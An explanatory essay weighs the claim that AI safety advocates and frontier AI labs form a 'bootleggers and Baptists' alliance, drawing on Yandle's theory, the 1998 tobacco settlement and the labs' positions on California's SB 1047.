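# Conflict between AI safety advocates and frontier AI labs as evidence against an alliance

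## What alliance are AI safety advocates and AI companies said to have?

Since 2023, investors, officials and free-market writers in the United States have argued that campaigners for AI safety rules and the leading AI companies form an alliance. They say the campaigners make the moral case for regulation, and the companies, which can afford to comply, gain rules that keep smaller rivals out. But the two groups have also fought each other over state bills and OpenAI's corporate structure, and in elections. Proponents of the claim have described different kinds of alliance, and how much those fights count against it depends on the kind.

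The companies are the frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, makes Claude. The other large American developers are Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Safety advocates are the groups and individuals who campaign for rules against severe harm from advanced AI. They include Encode, which began as a youth organisation; the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco; and The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies' conduct.

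### Bootleggers and Baptists

The alliance claim takes its structure from the American economist Bruce Yandle. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, to review proposed regulations, and he expected to teach the regulators some economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalled his surprise that many regulators already knew the economics and that people from the affected industries did not always oppose costly rules. Some even feared that he would get rid of the rules. He came to think that industry and labour want protection from competition, technological change and losses, and that a carefully built regulation can give them this while the public believes it serves only the common good.

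His example was laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws because they thought selling alcohol on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold untaxed liquor illegally, favoured them because the laws left them without legal competitors on Sundays. The two groups did not have to like each other or even meet.

The bootleggers and the Baptists still each needed something the other had. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle wrote that the Baptists give a regulation its visible moral foundation, which the bootleggers cannot do for themselves. The Baptists also help the bootleggers by monitoring enforcement. The bootleggers supply money and "grease the political machinery with some of their expected proceeds". Yandle held that neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions are enough alone. The economist Dwight Lee, in *Bootleggers,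 Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, makes the same point about the original case, where the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to win the ban.

A politician who backs the Sunday law gains from both groups. Voters feel they have endorsed a decent value, and the bootleggers help him with the costs of holding office. Regulators also like a flat ban because it is easy to administer. Few voters will look into who profits. A summary of Yandle's later work by the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank in North Carolina, attributes this to "rational ignorance": the benefits go to a few organised groups while each citizen bears a small share of the cost, so people outside the coalition have little reason to study the details.

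The two groups want different details in the rules. Baptists might support a ban on Sunday *consumption*, but bootleggers would not, because they want less competition, not less drinking. Yandle's best illustration is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required costly scrubbers at every newly built coal-fired power plant, whether or not it burned dirty coal. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal celebrated, as did most environmental groups, but miners of cleaner western coal had no reason to. Yandle therefore treated certain clauses, such as stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, as clues that bootleggers are involved. The equivalent in AI would be a rule that burdens newcomers more than the labs already at the frontier.

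### Four ways the two groups can interact

In 2014 Yandle and his grandson Adam Smith, also an economist, published a book-length version of the theory. It distinguishes four forms of interaction, which a Carolina Journal review describes.

In the covert form, bootleggers adopt the Baptists' language. Yandle described an example in a 1999 article. When members of Congress from oil-producing areas attacked the subsidy for corn-based ethanol, the National Corn Growers Association and its allies marked Earth Day 1998 by praising ethanol's effect on global warming, and the subsidy survived.

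In the noncooperative form, both groups pursue the same end separately, as with the protection of the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s. Environmentalists wanted the owl's habitat protected. The timber company Weyerhaeuser employed biologists to look for owls, though not on its own timberland. The resulting restrictions kept the company from using 320,000 acres but closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers, and lumber prices soared. Weyerhaeuser's first-quarter earnings in 1992 rose 81 per cent, to $86.6 million.

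In the cooperative form, bootleggers support the Baptist group directly, most obviously with money. In the coordinated form, politicians assemble the coalition. Smith and Yandle's main example is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. In their account, President Obama repeatedly reshaped the plan to win over health companies while he criticised big business in public.

A grant from a company to a campaign group would be evidence of cooperation, but two organisations' support for the same bill is evidence only of a shared aim. The theory predicts such shared aims even among people who otherwise detest each other. Carolina Journal's examples include anti-smoking campaigners and tobacco companies, who both supported the large tobacco settlement of the late 1990s.

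### Altman's request for regulation

A Senate hearing led people to apply the theory to AI. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Judiciary subcommittee and asked for regulation of his own industry. According to Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for the development and release of models above a capability threshold. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether an agency should oversee the work, and Altman replied that OpenAI would be "enthusiastic about that". Fox News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* that he proposed to another senator an agency that could grant and revoke licences.

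Senator Dick Durbin remarked that he could not recall large companies coming before Congress to "plead with us to regulate them". This would interest an economist of Yandle's school because the head of the best-known firm in the market was asking for licensing, a textbook barrier to entry. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the industry's methods, sat beside him and asked for much the same institution. He also wanted a new agency, and a safety review before wide deployment.

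AI companies did not all agree, however. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the same senators that she did not think a new agency was necessary, and she wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Altman's request was also general, and no bill with specific duties was under consideration when he made it. His testimony showed that his lab was willing to ask for licensing in public, but not whether it would support a particular law.

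Later that month the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Altman and other AI executives signed it along with scores of other leaders in the field, including safety advocates, though it did not commit them to any policy.

### The claim in its proponents' words

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave the claim its best-known form in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published on the firm's website in June 2023. He called the Baptists "naive ideologues" and the Bootleggers "cynical operators", and argued that the Bootleggers usually win. He cited the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 banking reform, as a precedent. In his view, reformers wanted it to rein in the banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks co-opted it and grew larger. In a line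 that Fudzilla (2023) quoted, he wrote that the AI companies would gain a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competitors.

So far, this account doesn't require any contact between the groups, since sincere Baptists can serve as cover without knowing it. But Andreessen also wrote that some Baptists are themselves Bootleggers, because they receive salaries or grants to spread alarm. This stretches Yandle's term, since a bootlegger in the original sense profits when the law shuts down a competitor, while a salaried researcher profits from public concern whether or not any law passes. Andreessen listed universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets as the sources of this money, but not AI companies.

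He also described concern about AI risk as a "cult" that had drawn in industry experts and wealthy donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. This argument from shared money, staff and social circles did much to make an alliance sound plausible, because joint planning would be easy if the same people financed, employed and befriended both sides. Andreessen gave little evidence of the overlap. Bankman-Fried is the only donor he names in that passage, and he traces no payment from a lab to an advocacy group.

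Yandle applied the model to AI the following year, in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. His version differs from Andreessen's in that he cast Altman in both roles. Altman was a Baptist because he appealed to the safety of the nation, and a potential bootlegger because a sheltered market could give OpenAI a first-mover's advantage and a hand in setting everyone else's standards. Yandle allowed that the appeal might be altruistic ("who can know?"). He wrote that Microsoft and Google then followed Altman, Microsoft by calling for licences and Google by calling for regulation more generally. Yandle's account is the covert form of the model, in which companies make the moral case themselves, and campaign groups barely appear in it.

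The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that AI safety advocates contribute to regulatory capture without intending to. It calls many of them "undoubtedly sincere" and says it would be unfair to accuse them of seeking to capture regulators. In its account, advocates persuade lawmakers that AI is dangerous, lawmakers write demanding rules, and the cost of compliance falls hardest on small firms and potential entrants. R Street also argues that incumbents have reason to want protection from competition, because quality-adjusted prices for generative AI models have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023 and the technical lead has passed back and forth among five or six companies. This is an argument about incentives, and R Street does not name a bill that a lab lobbied for. Its conclusion makes a stronger charge than its opening, saying that companies "partner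 with" the advocates.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, the background was Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law on transparency and whistleblower protection that no other major AI company had publicly backed before it passed. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing". He said the company preferred a federal standard and had turned to the state only because Congress had not acted, and he favoured thresholds that would protect start-ups.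 If a law has such thresholds and they work, the harm to start-ups that Sacks described is harder to explain, though the law could still burden one large lab more than another.

### What "regulatory capture" means

Sacks, Andreessen and R Street all refer to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, neither a foolish rule that no company sought nor a good rule that companies lobbied for is capture.

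In the classic theory of regulatory capture, which George Stigler published in 1971, established firms support strict rules in order to block new entrants. Most people who warn of capture in AI have this in mind. Later scholars widened the term to include companies that lobby for weak rules or for none. Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in early 2024. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics and think-tank researchers, but nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most of them did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority worried about rules that would be too weak, the reverse of what Andreessen feared. The sample is small, but the distinction between the two kinds of capture matters here because a company that wants weak rules does not need safety advocates as allies and can capture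 policy even if they all oppose it.

Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser's interests, and they cite Andreessen's essay as an example. His firm invests in technology start-ups, which strict rules could burden. That is a reason to check the charge, but it doesn't show that the charge is false, since Yandle's theory would predict self-interest among a rule's opponents as well as its supporters.

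### Three versions of the claim

In the strongest version, a *working partnership*, advocates and labs knowingly cooperate through money, staff or joint planning. This matches Smith and Yandle's cooperative form, and also their coordinated form, in which a politician brings the parties together. R Street's closing language implies such a partnership. Andreessen's remarks about paid alarmists come close, but they would describe a partnership with the labs only if the labs were paying.

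*Parallel support* is a weaker claim, that advocates and labs back the same rule for different reasons without working together. This is the noncooperative form, and Yandle's example of Sunday closing laws requires only this. It is also R Street's main argument. A proponent does not have to show a payment or a private meeting, but does have to identify an actual measure that both groups wanted.

In a *single-firm alliance*, the advocates side with one lab, usually Anthropic, against the others. Sacks's accusation is the natural starting point, but the words quoted from him concern only the company and mention no advocacy group. His charge becomes a claim about an alliance only if advocates also take Anthropic's money, plan with it or at least want the same laws. The main evidence people offer for this is Anthropic's later political spending. Quarrels between advocates and OpenAI or Meta are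 weak evidence against this version because its proponents expect them.

Yandle's own reading of Altman fits none of the three, because a company that uses the language of safety for its own ends may well be seeking capture but has no ally.

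## Which kinds of conflict would count against an alliance?

People who reject the alliance claim often point to the fights between safety advocates and labs. They argue that allies support the same measures, and the labs fought the measures that advocates wanted, so the two groups are not allies.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made this argument in 2024 about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophes. The Center for AI Safety and Encode co-sponsored the bill, Alexander supported it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Many opponents had called it a disguised attempt at regulatory capture by the big AI companies. Alexander replied that opposition to the bill from three of the biggest, OpenAI, Meta and Google, proved these opponents "exactly wrong".

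Some socialists had accused people who worry about AI catastrophe of serving the tech companies by exaggerating how powerful their products were. Alexander thought the fight had also shown that "AI doomers are willing to stand up to Big Tech". Unlike the labs' opposition, which is evidence about what the labs want, the advocates' persistence is evidence about whether they depend on the labs. A group that relied on a company's money or goodwill would have a reason to drop a bill that the company hated. But a group can be independent of three labs and close to a fourth. Alexander mentions that Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, also advised xAI on safety, and that xAI supported the bill.

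A month before the veto, the journalist Garrison Lovely had made a fuller version of the argument in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*. He reported strong support for the bill among AI safety groups and nearly uniform opposition from the AI industry, and he attributed the split to the bill's reliance on legal liability. He allowed that a licensing scheme might favour established companies, but "no firm wants to be exposed to more liability". Liability could also protect incumbents, since a large company can survive lawsuits that would bankrupt a small one, but SB 1047 would have exposed few small developers because it covered only the most expensive models.

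Lovely's explanation is more useful than a count of supporters and opponents because it shows why a lab might welcome one kind of regulation and fight another. It also limits what the argument can prove, since a lab could oppose SB 1047 and still want the licensing scheme that Andreessen feared. Altman had asked the Senate for licensing in 2023.

### Allies on one rule only

The premise that allies support the same measures is weak, because in Yandle's model they need to agree only on the one measure that unites them. The economist Art Carden, reviewing Smith and Yandle's book for the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, expected readers to object that real Baptist preachers would recoil at conspiring with bootleggers. He answered that Smith and Yandle claim only that the two groups support the same policy, not that they work together.

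Boudreaux and Meiners make a similar point about tobacco in *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (2020), a collection of essays in his honour. They write that anti-smoking campaigners truly dislike the cigarette companies but unintentionally help produce rules that benefit those companies.

Under the model, the groups also have a reason to fight. Yandle, Rotondi and colleagues (2008), in *Bootleggers, Baptists & Televangelists*, note that Baptists oppose alcohol in general, which rules out an open alliance with people who sell it. A proponent of parallel support can therefore accept that advocates and labs distrust each other, sue each other and disagree about most laws. It is harder for the proponent to explain why labs would try to defeat a rule that was supposed to enrich them.

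### Four tests for an episode

The argument from conflict needs the narrower premise that a company will not pay to defeat a particular rule it expects to profit from. Four things about a conflict then determine how much it counts against an alliance.

A dispute is strong evidence against parallel support only if it concerns a rule that both sides supposedly wanted. The dispute over SB 1047 meets this condition for critics who called that bill a capture attempt, but it matters less for critics who had a federal licensing agency in mind. A dispute over a company's structure or its treatment of critics doesn't concern a rule, so it is weak evidence against parallel support. It can still count against a working partnership, since partners rarely try to block each other's main projects.

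Another is *how much a company gives up* to oppose a bill. A letter of concern costs a company almost nothing, and it might send one about a bill it would readily accept. Spending on lobbying, advertising and elections, or losing a useful political ally, is harder to explain unless the company wants the bill to fail. The amount should be compared with what the company stands to gain or lose, because a sum that would fund a campaign group for years may be trivial to a lab. A bill's supporters can lose allies too. Lovely quoted a person working on SB 1047 who said that its author, state senator Scott Wiener, had lost many relationships and political partners over it. This suggests that Wiener was sincere, but it doesn't show what the labs wanted.

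It also matters who opposed the measure, because a lab, its executives, its investors and its trade group can have different interests. Alexander described the campaign against SB 1047 by Andreessen's firm, a16z, as especially public and confrontational. But a firm that invests in many start-ups would have reason to oppose a rule that protects the largest labs, even if the critics' theory were correct. An executive's personal donation may reflect private politics, and a trade group's position may be a compromise among its members. Opposition from investors or a trade group is stronger evidence about a lab when the lab paid for or directed it.

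The last is the *outcome*, meaning whether the two sides later settled on a text that favours incumbents. A company's refusal of a first draft may be a bargaining position, and if the company accepts a later draft, it has shown only that it disliked the earlier one. Lovely reported that Anthropic asked for extensive changes to SB 1047 and appeared to get most of them, including tighter limits on penalties before any harm occurs. Changes that burden newcomers more than existing labs would support the alliance claim, while changes that simply weaken everyone's duties would suggest that the industry captured the bill by diluting it.

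The same fight can count heavily against one version of the claim and not at all against another:

| Version of the claim | What it predicts | Conflict that counts against it | Conflict it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working partnership | Money, staff or plans pass between advocates and labs, and partners avoid costly attacks on each other | A lab spends heavily to defeat its supposed partner's main bill, or the advocates try to block the lab's main plans | Arguments over details, or fights with labs outside the partnership |
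| Parallel support | Advocates and labs both back a particular rule | Labs spend heavily to defeat that rule | Hostility over anything else |
| Single-firm alliance | Advocates and one lab back the same bills or candidates, while other labs may oppose them | The favoured lab and the advocates fight each other at real cost | Any fight with the other labs |

### How much one fight should change an estimate

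A conflict is evidence against the alliance claim to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that the claim is true after seeing the conflict equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the conflict if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

The following numbers are invented to show the method. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a lab privately wants a certain safety bill because it would hold back rivals. The lab then spends money to defeat the bill. If the lab wanted the bill, the chance of its doing this might be 10 per cent. If it did not want the bill, the chance might be 60 per cent, because some companies that dislike a bill stay quiet and leave the fight to others. The likelihood ratio is 10 to 60, or one to six.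 The starting odds were even, so the new odds are one to six, and the probability that the lab wanted the bill falls from 50 to about 14 per cent:

(0.5 × 0.10) ÷ (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.14

Suppose instead that an advocacy group publishes a harsh report on the lab's safety practices. Yandle's model leads us to expect hostility between the groups, so the chance of such a report might be 70 per cent whether or not the lab wants the bill. The ratio is one to one, so the estimate stays at 50 per cent, even if the report is fierce and gets a lot of press.

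If OpenAI is just as likely to spend money against a bill whether or not advocates are allied with Anthropic, someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance of that alliance should still think so after learning of the spending.

A defender of the alliance claim would probably object to the 10 per cent figure. If companies often attack early drafts of laws that they hope to reshape and then support, the right figure might be 40 per cent. With the other figure still at 60 per cent, the estimate would fall only to 40 per cent. Anyone who accepts the change from 10 to 40 per cent should pay more attention to a law's final text than to the fight over its early drafts.

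Opposition from several labs is also weaker evidence than it would be if the labs acted independently, because they read the same bill, employ similar lawyers and may belong to the same trade groups. Once one lab has opposed a bill, opposition from the next is less surprising under either hypothesis. If three labs each supplied independent evidence at one to six, the combined odds would be one to 216, and the probability would drop below half a per cent. Opposition from three labs should move the estimate further than opposition from one, but not nearly that far.

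### The tobacco settlement

The 1998 American tobacco settlement is a hard case for the argument that conflict is evidence against an alliance. It followed decades of litigation and lobbying battles but, by Yandle's account, gave the cigarette companies a cartel.

Smokers had sued tobacco companies since the 1950s with almost no success. In 1994 states began to sue for the cost of treating sick smokers. According to Yandle and colleagues, the four largest companies reached a deal in June 1997 with many state attorneys general and most of the private lawyers in the cases. The companies would pay $365 billion in return for protection from many future lawsuits, limits on regulation, and terms to stop companies outside the deal from taking their customers.

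Congress had to approve the deal, and health groups, many of them outraged, pressed for tougher terms. California Healthline's *Settlement* reported that twenty health groups ended a rift in February 1998 and united against legal protection for cigarette makers. The leading Senate bill removed that protection and raised the payments to $516 billion. The companies responded with a $40 million advertising campaign against the bill, which failed in June 1998.

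The companies' $40 million campaign to defeat a national tobacco law showed that they rejected its price, but it left open whether they would accept a lower one. They had agreed to a milder version of the law a year earlier, and the campaign cost a tiny fraction of the $516 billion at stake. Someone who applied the argument from conflict that month could still have cited the campaign as good evidence against an alliance, because the companies were funding it themselves while health groups wanted to strengthen the law.

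Five months later they did, agreeing to pay about $206 billion under the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. The Vermont Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorneys General Announce Tobacco Settlement Proposal* (1998) that the companies would also curb their advertising, fund a $1.5 billion anti-smoking campaign and open secret industry documents.

Yandle and colleagues argue that the terms turned the industry into a cartel. A small manufacturer outside the agreement could join and make payments if its sales grew beyond a set level, stay out and put 150 per cent of what it would have owed into escrow as security against future claims, or leave the business. The large companies could also cut their payments if they lost enough market share, which gave the states a financial reason to keep newcomers out. Philip Morris soon raised its wholesale price by 45 cents a pack and others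 followed, according to CancerNetwork's *Activists Worry Tobacco Settlement Ceded Too Much*. By 2001 the wholesale price had more than doubled.

The agreement's terms favoured the incumbents, but they were better at raising prices than at keeping rivals out. Yandle and colleagues report that new companies had taken 10 to 15 per cent of the market by 2003. *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, raises antitrust concerns about the agreement but finds "no evident shift in industry concentration".

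Accounts differ on whether this was an alliance with the health campaigners. Yandle told Carolina Journal that groups such as the American Lung Association had lobbied hard for a settlement and celebrated it, as the companies did. News reports from the time contradict him. The Los Angeles Times article *Health Groups Decry Tobacco Settlement* reported that every major public health organisation in California denounced the proposal, and that the American Heart Association called it a sellout. California Healthline's *Tobacco Deal* reported that the American Lung Association's director said the states should reject it. California Healthline's *Tobacco Settlement* reported his organisation's complaint that attorneys general outside the talks would have only two business days to review the terms.

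The 2008 paper that Yandle co-wrote fits these reports better than his interview does. Yandle and his colleagues argue that health groups had by then grown wary of rules that ended up helping the industry, so the companies found other partners in the state attorneys general and private lawyers. Yandle and his colleagues call these partners "televangelists" because they used the campaigners' moral language while seeking votes or fees. The private lawyers received more than $11 billion. These partners could accept terms that a sincere opponent of smoking would refuse, such as tying state budgets to future cigarette sales.

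Some campaigners were more involved in the negotiations than this suggests. A memo in the files of the White House Domestic Policy Council describes the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids as "intimately involved" in the talks that led to the 1997 deal. Opinions also changed later. The American Lung Association (2018) celebrated the agreement on its twentieth anniversary as a public health accomplishment, but later approval is poor evidence of an alliance at the time.

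The long conflict was therefore enough to predict that most of the health groups would oppose the final deal, but not that the companies would accept regulation once the terms suited them. In AI, the parallel would be a lab that helps kill a bill and then agrees on a friendlier one with a governor or legislators while the advocates object. That could be regulatory capture, but it would not be an alliance between the lab and the advocates.

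The largest company can also change its position on a rule. In 1996 the tobacco industry sued to stop the Food and Drug Administration from claiming authority over cigarettes. By 2007 Altria, the former Philip Morris, supported bills in Congress to give the agency that authority. Its market share was 51 per cent, according to a commentary in the magazine Regulation (2007). A proponent of the single-firm version could cite this as a precedent for a leading lab coming to favour rules it once resisted. The precedent makes such a change plausible, but only a lab's own record can show whether it has made one.

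### Could the fights be staged?

A defender of the alliance claim can reply that labs and advocates only pretend to fight. Alexander observed that opponents of SB 1047 kept calling the bill a big-company plot even after three big companies had opposed it. They could hold that position consistently if they believed the conflict was staged.

Secret cooperation between companies and campaigners is plausible. Yandle and colleagues note that such coalitions have to hide their links to the bootleggers because voters would disapprove. Carden describes moral campaigns that depend on generous corporate donations and others that special interests create from scratch. He also recalls reading about firms that covertly stirred up campaigns against Walmart. In these cases, though, the companies hid their support and otherwise kept quiet. To stage a fight, a company must also publicly oppose a rule it privately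 wants, and avoid defeating it.

SB 1047 is hard to explain as a staged conflict, because the opponents won. If the labs had secretly wanted the bill, their pretended opposition would have helped defeat it. One could answer that they were building up the advocates' credibility for a later law. But if both the passage and the defeat of a bill count in favour of the theory, it no longer predicts anything about bills.

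In the earlier invented example, a lab that secretly wanted a bill had a 10 per cent chance of spending money against it. Suppose one in ten such labs would stage a fight, and that those labs would always spend the money. The chance that a lab that secretly wanted the bill spends money against it then rises to 19 per cent, and the estimated probability that a lab wanted the bill, given that it spent money against it, rises from 14 to 24 per cent. That probability would return to 50 per cent only if more than half of the labs that secretly wanted a bill staged a fight against it.

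Direct evidence would settle the matter better than such estimates. It could be a hidden payment from a lab to a group that was attacking it, private messages in which a lab's lobbyists told legislators to ignore its public opposition, or an advance agreement on which amendments each side would demand and which it would concede. If a lab's lobbying stopped whenever a bill seemed likely to fail, that would be weaker evidence, since the lab might have other reasons to stop. Internal records do sometimes become public, as when whistleblowers and lawsuits exposed tens of thousands of pages that the tobacco companies had kept secret.

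## Did the leading labs support California's SB 1047?

Most of the leading labs did not support SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill up to its passage in August 2024. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them and then gave the bill qualified approval. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed it.

Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator for San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, helping to draft it and lobbying for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode, then called Encode Justice; and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns for guaranteed income and against monopoly power. An anti-monopoly group would be a strange partner in a scheme to shelter large companies from competition, although it could still help them unintentionally, as the Baptists helped the bootleggers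 in Yandle's account.

### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) and more than $100 million in computing power to train. Kohler (2024) traced the computing threshold to President Biden's executive order on AI in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on additional data) took on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing figures, but it could not lower the dollar figures, which would change only with inflation. It therefore could not have extended the law to a start-up that trained its own model for $20 million.

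SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A harm did not count if the model only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

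Under the bill, a developer had to secure a covered model against theft and misuse and build the means to shut it down before training it. The developer also had to write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to test the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The bill also protected employees and contractors who reported dangers.

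SB 1047 would have required a developer to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after releasing a model, but not to get anyone's permission first. By contrast, the licensing agency that Altman asked the US Senate for in 2023 could have refused or revoked approval.

The attorney general would enforce the law in court. The penalty for a first violation would be up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for any later one. These penalties would apply only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek court orders and damages, including punitive damages, and the bill did not cap damages. Contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers would be void, and judges could disregard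 corporate structures set up to avoid liability.

### How each company responded

No large technology company had publicly supported SB 1047 by the summer of 2024, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. An analysis for the Assembly Judiciary Committee listed Google as opposed unless amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed. Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against the bill directly or belonged to trade groups that did, such as TechNet and Chamber of Progress. Transformer acknowledges that companies do not necessarily share every position of the groups they join.

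Google and Meta continued to oppose the bill after legislators softened it in August. This is stronger evidence of opposition than "oppose unless amended", which is openly a bargaining position, or "concerns", which commits a company to even less. On 11 September, Kohler listed both companies, OpenAI and many industry associations among those that had mobilised against the bill. These opponents argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the development of models, and that the bill would hurt innovation and American competitiveness.

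In July, Anthropic's position was "support if amended". After the August changes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but added that the company was not certain. Kohler called this "measured support". He noted that Anthropic expected serious misuse of AI within perhaps one to three years and that it doubted the market or Congress would adequately address the risk. Other observers called the company neutral because Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

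Anthropic did not act like a committed ally, whether its position is called support or neutrality. It used its influence to weaken the advocates' main bill, and its approval came late and with reservations. But this doesn't rule out an alliance between the advocates and Anthropic alone, since by September 2024 they were on roughly the same side, against OpenAI, Google and Meta.

Musk wrote on X in late August that the decision was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. He was suing OpenAI at the time and may have liked the bill partly because OpenAI opposed it, but it would have bound xAI in the same way. If the single-firm claim rests on the companies' positions on SB 1047, xAI, which Hendrycks advised, is at least as good a candidate for the favoured lab as Anthropic, though critics rarely mention it.

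### OpenAI's case against the bill

OpenAI (2024) objected to the bill in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August and copied to Newsom. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that OpenAI supported the bill's focus on developing and deploying frontier models safely. But he argued that the federal government should write the rules, because weapons risks are a matter of national security and federal agencies have the expertise to handle them. He wrote that states would dilute that expertise if they competed for the few people with the right skills. He also warned of a "patchwork of state laws" and quoted the California congresswoman Zoe Lofgren on the risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from the state.

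Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill, which is nearly right. Kwon named particular provisions, including the safety protocols, the attorney general's enforcement role and a new Board of Frontier Models, but he objected that a state would be in charge of them. He did not argue that any of the tests, audits or shutdown duties was unworkable or too expensive.

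SB 1047 would not have stood in the way of a national law, which weakened Kwon's federal argument. Under its text, the act would not apply where federal law preempted it, and Wiener said that he would welcome strong federal legislation to replace it, according to Kohler. Kwon listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. As he described them, they would give congressional backing to the federal AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and improve AI education, but none would place a duty on developers. He also pointed to voluntary commitments that the leading labs had made to the White House. OpenAI was therefore rejecting a binding state law in favour of federal measures that were mostly voluntary or not yet in force.

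Kwon did not mention licensing, though Altman had proposed it to senators fifteen months earlier. If OpenAI still wanted a licensing agency to keep out rivals, a letter about the proper form of federal regulation would have been a natural place to ask for one.

### Employees who disagreed

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI, answered its letter opposing the bill within days. They wrote that they had left because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, and they accused Altman of calling for regulation and then opposing it once a real bill existed. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, signed a letter in their personal capacities supporting SB 1047.

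The signatories were a small, self-selected share of the labs' workforce, so the letter is poor evidence of what most employees thought. It is better evidence against Andreessen's argument from shared staff and social circles. People with ties to both the labs and the safety movement lobbied against the position of their employers or former employers, and those still at OpenAI, Google or Meta took some professional risk. The bill's whistleblower clause would have protected people in their position by barring developers from stopping or punishing staff who took safety concerns to the attorney general.

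### Why investors called the bill a moat

Two start-up investors, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, opposed the bill most loudly. They portrayed it as the market leaders' attempt to build a "moat", a barrier that protects established companies from competitors. Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz had set up a campaign website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Y Combinator organised a letter in which start-ups claimed that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false".

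The bill did carry a criminal penalty at that point. The July version required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, according to a digest on Plural Policy's legislative tracking site. But perjury means lying under oath, which is very different from failing to foresee what a customer will do.

The moat argument was stronger against the first drafts of SB 1047 than against the final bill. In the spring, the California Senate Judiciary Committee was considering a definition that covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one, with no minimum cost. Because training methods improve each year, developers need less and less computing power to reach a given level of performance, so the law would eventually have covered much smaller companies. Legislators later added a $100 million threshold,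 which removed most of that problem. The final bill did the opposite of what Yandle's bootleggers would want, because it imposed duties on a lab with a $100 million model but not on a start-up with a cheaper one.

A better version of the argument concerns open models, whose developers publish their weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's output) for anyone to download and adapt. Meta was the best-known American company to do this, and many start-ups built on its models. SB 1047 required a developer to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from copies of its model, including those that other people had modified in certain ways. A cautious company might have stopped publishing its weights. Start-ups would then have had to buy access to closed models from companies such as OpenAI.

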